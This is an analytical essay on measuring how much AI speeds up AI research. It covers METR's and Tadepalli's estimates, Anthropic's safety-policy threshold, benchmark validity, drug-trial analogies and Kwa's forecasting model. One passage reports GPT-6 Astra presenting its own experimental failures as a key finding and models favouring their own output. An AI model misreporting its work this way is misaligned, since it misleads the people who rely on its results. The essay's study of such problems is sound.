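The pace rose from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. If we remove AI but keep the extra chips, the pace falls to 1.87, so AI contributed 71 percent of the gain. But if the company bought the chips only because AI had made them worth buying, removing AI removes the chips too. The pace then falls to 1, and AI contributed the whole gain. If we instead keep AI and remove the chips, the pace falls to 2.14, so AI alone would have produced only 38 percent of the gain. The Shapley value, which averages AI's contribution over the two orders in which AI and the chips could be added, gives AI 55 percent, almost exactly Tadepalli's split.

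So the right share depends on the decision being made. A forecaster who wants to know whether better AI will speed up progress should credit AI with any compute it causes companies to buy, as long as they can keep buying it. A government considering a limit on experiment compute should ask how much of the gain would be lost if AI stayed but the extra chips were removed. In the example, the limit would remove 62 percent of the gain. Tadepalli argues that his result supports rules that restrict research compute. His figure of 44 percent is not a direct answer to either question, but it shows that METR's 80 percent may include a large contribution from chips. He suggests that METR may have knowingly counted the effect of the extra compute as part of AI's.

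### Did experiment compute really grow faster?

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, but has no data showing that the company bought it. Extra compute can explain the acceleration only if compute for experiments grew faster than its earlier trend. AI companies were already adding chips quickly before October 2025. Cotra explains that new ideas get harder to find, and that growth in compute and staff had offset this, keeping the pace of progress roughly constant.

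In interviews with METR, one researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked, according to Barlark, and another said they were now limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code. These comments suggest that extra compute would have been very useful, but that Anthropic had not supplied as much as its researchers wanted. If so, compute contributed less than Tadepalli's model assumes.

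His claim that AI's share is below half also depends on the price of chips. If each doubling of experiment compute made the next chip about 15 percent more expensive, Anthropic would buy somewhat less experiment compute and AI's share would rise to half. Some increase seems likely, because a company short of chips has to take chips for experiments from training or from paying customers. Todd reported in spring 2026 that the price of renting compute had risen 30 percent in four months, after years of falling about 30 percent a year.

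For AI alone to account for 80 percent of the faster progress, the cost of an extra chip would have to rise much more steeply, about 2.5 times with every doubling, according to a calculation by Tadepalli that Barlark reports. He also doesn't think Anthropic was merely slow to move chips into research. For AI's share to reach 80 percent, the company would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, even though dividing up compute is one of the decisions AI companies think about most.

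AI's share also depends on the exponents. With a labor exponent of 0.7, the top of the range Greenblatt considers plausible, the share would be 56 percent instead of 44. Tadepalli replies that companies should spend on each input roughly in proportion to what it contributes, and that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. This check is sensible but hard to apply to Anthropic, because Epoch AI could not separate the company's staff costs from its other expenses.

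AI can also get more work out of existing chips, which makes it harder to separate the contributions of labor and compute. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025 and that Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Real training code has usually been optimized more than a test problem, so the gains there must be far smaller. But if AI made Anthropic's experiments run even twice as fast, researchers could test twice as many ideas on the same chips. That increase would look like growth in experiment compute, even though AI caused all of it.

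Another point in favour of Tadepalli's account is that it requires a smaller researcher uplift. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes an uplift of 5.3 if experiment compute stays on its previous trend. If compute grows in step with labor, it takes only 2.5, which is Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. Cotra assumes that compute did not grow faster, so her account requires a much larger uplift. She estimates that doubling the pace would take an uplift of 4 to 9 at first and perhaps 10 to sustain, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which supports her account, but people have badly overestimated their own speed-up before.

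### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR and Anthropic also disagreed about how to describe the acceleration in public. On August 14, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company wrote in the report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

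METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

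METR has the stronger argument. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and METR's later interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The public wording presented Anthropic as below 2, even though the estimate could easily fall on either side. Anthropic could reply that an acceleration of 1.97 has several causes, and that if AI was responsible for 80 percent of it, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. But that would not justify leaving out the company's own view that the factor might exceed 2.

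The difference mattered because 2 is the warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Tadepalli's problem also matters in practice, because it affects whether Anthropic meets the threshold. As Cotra summarises the policy, Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and if this is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. The summary doesn't specify how to count compute the company bought because AI had made compute more useful. Depending on whether that compute is counted as a separate input or credited to AI, the same data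 could put Anthropic well below the threshold or past it.

Cotra thinks METR's findings show Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic first told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, it said it had done so, but based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### What would settle the shares

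The most useful missing data are monthly figures for experiment compute, starting well before October 2025. If they show no change of trend, Tadepalli's explanation fails. If experiment compute began to grow much faster at about the time the models began to improve faster, METR's 80 percent would need to be divided. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures, but a series of snapshots would be needed to show a change of trend.

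*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such records could work. A company would log the hours and purpose of every job on its chips, and publish the totals for research, serving customers and other uses. Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to verify that companies were slowing down. They think that with extra auditing the error could be as low as about 6 percent, even if a company tried to cheat. The same records would show when experiment compute grew and by how much.

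METR has piloted an experiment that researchers could use to measure AI's effect on labor. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

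This design avoids two problems that spoiled METR's earlier trials. Participants can't hold back their favourite tasks, because everyone gets the same one, and nobody has to work without AI. But it compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. It also covers a single task with a clear measure of success, the kind of work where AI tends to help most.

A larger version could also vary compute. Anthropic could randomly give research teams either its newest model or an older one, and either their usual experiment compute or several times as much. The results would replace the formula's estimates in the four rows of the table above with measurements, and show how much AI and compute depend on each other. The tasks would have to last long enough for teams to run out of chips, since a team with compute to spare gains nothing from more.

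Even that experiment would not show whether Anthropic would have bought the extra chips without AI. The company's old budgets are probably the best evidence on that. If its plans from early 2025 already included the experiment compute it used in 2026, AI did not cause the purchase. If Anthropic increased the planned amount after its researchers began to run out of chips for AI-generated experiments, much of the extra compute counts toward AI's counterfactual contribution.

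## What drug trials and past waves imply for forecasts of automated AI research

Earlier waves of computing sped up almost every step before human trials, yet drug companies got no more drugs for their money. This is probably because trials stayed slow and the cheaper tests before them did not reliably predict what would help patients. AI developers also have an expensive final test and cheaper ones that stand in for it. The more these tests resemble those used in drug development, the more past waves should temper forecasts of automated AI research.

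### Between mathematics and medicine

An AI researcher can test an idea on a small model with little compute, but finds out how much the idea matters only when the developer trains a large model and people start to use the model.

| | Mathematics | AI research | Drug development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive test | A checked proof | A large training run, then real use | A Phase III trial |
| Time for that test | About a day or less, once the proof is in Lean | Weeks to months | One to four years |
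| Cost of that test | Small | Often hundreds of millions of dollars | About $20 million on average, often far more |
| Cheaper substitute | Rarely needed | Small training runs and benchmarks | Cell cultures and animals |
| Permission needed | None | Usually none | A regulator's, before the first human trial |

A large training run can cost more than most Phase III trials, so no developer can afford many of them. But a run takes only months. A developer that trained a major model every six months would learn from 24 of them in the 12 years that a typical drug needs. If it spent a year on the wrong goal, it could still change course. The 10 to 20 years that past research technologies took to affect medicines are therefore a poor guide to how long AI will take to affect AI research.

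Regulation also slows drug research more than AI research. A drug company needs permission before it tests a new compound in people, but an AI developer can usually start an experiment as soon as it has the chips. Governments could start requiring permission for AI experiments too, and progress would then come later than forecast from the current pace.

A large training run is in one respect a worse test than a drug trial, because a new model usually differs from the previous one in many ways. A Phase III trial gives one drug to a random group of patients, so it measures that drug's effect. With a training run, the developer learns whether the whole package of changes worked, but has to judge each change from smaller experiments, even though some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one.

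How much proxy tests matter depends on what the researchers want. Researchers who want training code to run faster can measure success directly within minutes, and their work resembles mathematics. Those who want a model that can choose promising research projects have to rely on benchmarks, much as drug researchers rely on mice and cell cultures. Scannell and Bosley's point that a poor test wastes most of the benefit of extra candidates would apply here too.

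### How well do benchmarks predict real work?

On SWE-bench Verified, AI models fix problems in real software, and automated tests grade the results. In a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, researchers found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. A forecaster who counted every passing change as usable would have overestimated AI's useful output about twofold.

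The problem remains even when benchmarks use more realistic tasks. OpenAI built its GDPval benchmark from real tasks in many occupations, with help from hundreds of experts. GPT-5.2 matched those experts soon after the benchmark's release, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that AI's economic effects remained muted. The essay attributes this gap to the need for quick, repeatable grading, which limits benchmarks to tidy tasks with clear endings.

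Epoch AI therefore began testing models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. The leaders in October 2026 were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 164 and 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that each met 65 percent of the requirements on Epoch's own tasks, so the index was a good guide to performance in that round.

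A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra again roughly tied on the index, where Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that on Epoch's tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model had gained several points on the index without improving on Epoch's tasks. None of the six models in the November test met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

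Epoch's tasks are only one sample of real work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. So two serious attempts to measure useful work produced different results about which model is better. A company choosing a model should test the candidates on its own work, and a forecaster should not read much into a difference of a few points on any one scale.

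A model that scores 65 percent also can't necessarily do 65 percent of the work. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with a probability of 65 percent, it will meet all ten about 1 percent of the time. At 82 percent, it will do so about 14 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, about 60 percent of the time. So when scores improve steadily, the share of tasks completed in full can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. Epoch has already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step.

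The mistakes matter more for AI research than the averages. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In the November test, Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An automated laboratory that made errors like these would work faster but choose the wrong ideas.

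Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested research ability more directly. They asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best attempts achieved only 15 percent of the human method's performance gain.

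These are early results for a single invention, and large developers can give their agents far more computing power. Still, AI's work in AI research fell well short of an ordinary good paper in the same autumn that it helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. One plausible reason is that a proof can be checked with certainty using little computing power, while a training experiment needs much more and gives noisy results.

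Scores on tests of real work are improving rapidly but remain low. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance projects, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. When the index came out, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

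If AI improves as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, a low score on the hard ones today means only that AI will reach the same level on them later. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete half the time. As of February 2026, time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, which come mostly from software tasks. But both were doubling about twice a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, computer use by sight is about three years behind the headline figures.

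### Would automated research chase the wrong goals?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, AI policy researcher Reed (2026) doubts that AI will keep getting better at hard tasks if AI research moves inside data centres. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects automated researchers to keep raising benchmark scores without producing the same gains outside the laboratory.

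He starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it can practise. To show how unusual coding is, he imagines that the internet had never existed, and guesses that AI developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing data. He thinks developers are in that position now for most jobs. For example, people have written a great deal about how to run a company, but they have recorded hardly any of the individual decisions and their results. Algorithms that learn more from each example would not help much if there were no relevant examples.

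Automated researchers could try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed replies that they would have no way to check the simulation. If a model scored higher on a test of winning elections, only a real election could show whether it had become a better politician. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he adds that some information, such as what customers will pay for a new product, doesn't exist until people make their choices, so even a perfect simulator could not contain it. Reed concludes that developers will have to put AI to work throughout the economy before it can surpass people in most fields, and that this will be slow.

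One reader replied that the ability to handle new situations sometimes appears suddenly. In *grokking*, a neural network memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, begins to solve new ones. If broad skills arrive like this, future systems may not rely on practice as past ones did. The same reader thought companies could get enough practice data from a few industries where AI is easy to deploy. Neither reply refutes Reed, because nobody knows how much data a sudden gain would need or how well skills from those industries would transfer.

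A more practical problem with the argument is that AI developers sell their models to businesses and can learn from how customers use them, at least when customers agree to share the data. Reed would say this is just the slow route he predicts, but it may not be very slow if customers adopt each model within weeks of its release.

Reed's argument also applies much less to AI research than to other work. He makes an exception for coding, because a program is already text and a computer can run it. He also grants that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer, since its researchers use its models every day and quickly notice when they fail. So Reed could be right about medicine, politics and management even if AI automated most AI research. In that case, forecasters who expect automated research to produce better-than-human AI in every field within a year would be wrong about what follows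 automation, but not about its date.

Some parts of AI research, including choosing which problem to work on, have no quick test. Epoch's results suggest that models are weakest at these parts. *We tried to automate Epoch* reports that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

### How forecasting models use uplift

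The *AI Futures Model*, from the group behind the scenario AI 2027, uses estimates of uplift to predict when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass people at nearly all mental work. The 2025 update, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding.

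The *AI Futures Model* has 33 parameters, and Thomas Kwa of METR thinks it depends too heavily on one of them, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. By his account, changing that parameter could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. His own model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters and leaves out time horizons. It consists of two equations:

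d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*f* / (1 − *f*) = (*C* × *S* / *E*)^*v*

*S* is how efficiently AI software uses computing power, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. This is why the first equation divides *L* by 1 − *f*. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labor and computing power help, and β sets how quickly software gets harder to improve.

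The second equation gives the share of tasks that AI can automate. *C* × *S* is *effective compute*, which counts better software as if it were extra chips. AI can do half the tasks when effective compute reaches *E*, and *v* controls how fast that share rises afterward. If *v* is in the middle of Kwa's range, effective compute has to grow about 17-fold to raise the share from 50 to 73 percent.

Kwa assumed that AI had automated 25 to 50 percent of tasks in January 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2. His median forecast is that AI will automate 99 percent of AI research in 2032. He spent only about 15 hours on the model and calls the parameter values educated guesses. The model also can't be checked against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025. Earlier waves of computing have known outcomes, which is one reason to look at them.

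In this model, automating 99 percent of the tasks puts 100 times as many people on each remaining task. With α at about 0.21, the middle of Kwa's assumptions, that makes research only 2.6 times as productive, which isn't enough by itself to start an explosion. Automating 90 percent would make research 1.6 times as productive. Most of the growth in research comes from extra computing power. The model leaves out the possibility that AI develops much better judgment than people about which experiments to run, so the true gain could be far larger.

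### If the uplift is half as large

In Kwa's model, uplift is 1 / (1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, so *f* / (1 − *f*) is uplift minus 1. Suppose a company believes at the end of 2026 that its uplift is 4, but it is actually 2. The company would then think AI has automated 75 percent of research tasks, when it has automated half.

An uplift of 100 corresponds to 99 percent automation. The company thinks its effective compute must grow by a factor of (99/3)^(1/*v*) to reach that level, but the correct factor is 99^(1/*v*), which is 3^(1/*v*) times larger. With 1/*v* at 2.85, the middle of Kwa's range, these factors are about 21,000 and 490,000, so the company needs about 23 times as much effective compute as it thinks.

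Effective compute grows so fast that a 23-fold gap amounts to only a year or two of progress. Kwa assumed that at the start of 2026 software efficiency was improving fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that pace, the company would close the gap in 1.2 years. In the model, staff and chips grow more slowly from 2029, so by the early 2030s effective compute grows only about fivefold a year and closing the same gap takes about two years.

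| Uplift at the end of 2026 | Share of tasks automated | Growth in effective compute still needed | 99 percent automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 21,000-fold | Around autumn 2031 |
| 2 | 50% | 490,000-fold | Around autumn 2033 |

The dates come from Kwa's equations, using the midpoints of his other ranges and assuming that software still improves fivefold a year at the end of 2026. The dates are much less certain than the gap between them, which depends on *v*. Across Kwa's range for *v*, the company could be 5 to 100 times further from its goal than it believes.

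A twofold error in estimating uplift throws the forecast date off by more when uplift is low than when it is high. If the company believed its uplift was 2 but it was actually 1, AI would have automated nothing, and the equations could not give a date. Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 were especially vulnerable to this error because nobody could be sure then that AI sped up research.

Errors of a factor of two are easy to make. Kwa notes that uplift in his model is equivalent to parallel labor acceleration, which measures AI's help as extra staff instead of extra speed and so tends to be higher than researcher uplift. Entering a researcher uplift of 2 into this model would therefore make AI look less advanced than it is, and the forecast could be a year or more too late. If staff overestimated how much AI helps them, the forecast would instead be too early.

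Two years is still small compared with the other uncertainties. In Kwa's analysis, the date depends most on *v* and β, and only modestly on the other parameters. Past waves of computing are mainly evidence about those two. The value of *v* is low if the tasks that AI can't yet do are much harder to automate than the ones it has taken over, as happened with the steps of drug discovery, and β is high if good ideas are running out quickly. Kwa found that unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it, the date would fall after 2036 only if automation is slow and returns diminish sharply.

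Both equations assume, however, that enough effective compute will automate any given share of the tasks. Drug research offers a reason to doubt this. Some steps stayed slow no matter how much computing power companies bought, because the companies lacked data about patients. If more compute also couldn't automate a tenth of AI research, uplift in Kwa's model could never pass 10, and automation would never reach 99 percent.

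### Forecasters have mostly been too slow

Anyone who took past waves as a reason to be cautious about AI's own progress would have forecast it badly in recent years. Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on general forecasting questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

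Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94 percent by September. Mathematics is the sort of field where AI should progress fastest, so a forecaster can't assume that progress in automating AI research will exceed predictions in the same way.

Revenue is harder to dismiss than benchmark scores, because customers pay for tools they find useful. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. This shows AI became useful sooner than people expected, but customers will also pay a lot for a tool that helps with their work without automating it.

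The caution is compatible with the recent record. Earlier waves of computing also delivered faster chips and better tools on schedule or early, but the tools changed the final output disappointingly little. A forecaster can therefore expect AI to gain new abilities sooner than most people predict, and still expect each one to speed up research less than it first seems to.

Forecasters disagreed about that second step in a small study from August 2025. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked 8 people with expertise in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent.

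METR then asked how certain test results would change these estimates. If AI beat human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 percent. Both groups thought that beating people on day-long tasks would be weak evidence, because many of them already expected it by 2027. They also agreed that chip supply was unlikely to speed up sharply, and that improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely source of acceleration.

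The experts and superforecasters remained far apart on the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18 percent for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI could do almost anything people can, while many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

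The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. Todd's results are a reason to give the superforecasters' 8 percent less weight, as is METR's 2026 finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, though METR used a different measure and a later starting point. Neither is much evidence about the consequences. The superforecasters' doubts about those rest on the same kind of physical bottlenecks that slowed drug development.

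### Evidence that could change minds

Toner and colleagues' workshop concluded that new data may not resolve such disputes, because each camp can explain away results that favour the other. In METR's pilot, superforecasters said in advance which result would change their minds, which could partly address this problem by making that result harder for them to dismiss. The pilot also found that another high score on a day-long benchmark probably won't help, because few people would learn anything from it.

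In March 2026, researchers at Oxford and the AI policy organisation GovAI proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, according to the newsletter Import AI. The metrics are meant to give warning before AI can improve itself without much human help. Outsiders can already collect some relevant data. According to METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush have looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. METR has also sorted the improvements in a public contest to train a small language model quickly into those made by people and those made by AI agents.

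Only developers can supply the rest, and they have begun to publish a little. On December 4, Lifland (2026, *Seth Lifland's Shortform*) noticed that Anthropic had disclosed results from the main training stage of its models and mentioned an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on the company's version of Epoch's index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model. Lifland compared the gap to the one between two earlier releases, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and another reader calculated that it fit the existing trend. One figure can't show whether the pace is changing, but regular figures for unreleased models would give outsiders several more weeks or months of warning.

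For a model like Kwa's, the most useful measurement would be how much more research AI takes over as it improves. Kwa suggests repeating uplift studies, comparing older AI models with newer ones on the same work, and listing the tasks that researchers hand to AI each year. If the list keeps growing at the same rate but contains only coding, data analysis and other work with a clear measure of success, the remaining tasks may be harder than Kwa's model assumes.

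Developers could also measure AI's research judgment directly. Before testing each idea on a small model, they could record whether a person or an AI proposed it, then compare how often each group's ideas still work on a larger model. This would be AI research's equivalent of a Phase II success rate. Distinguishing a 40 percent success rate from a 29 percent one takes about 290 results in each group. The drug industry may not have that many for AI-discovered drugs until well into the 2030s, but a large AI developer could have them within months.
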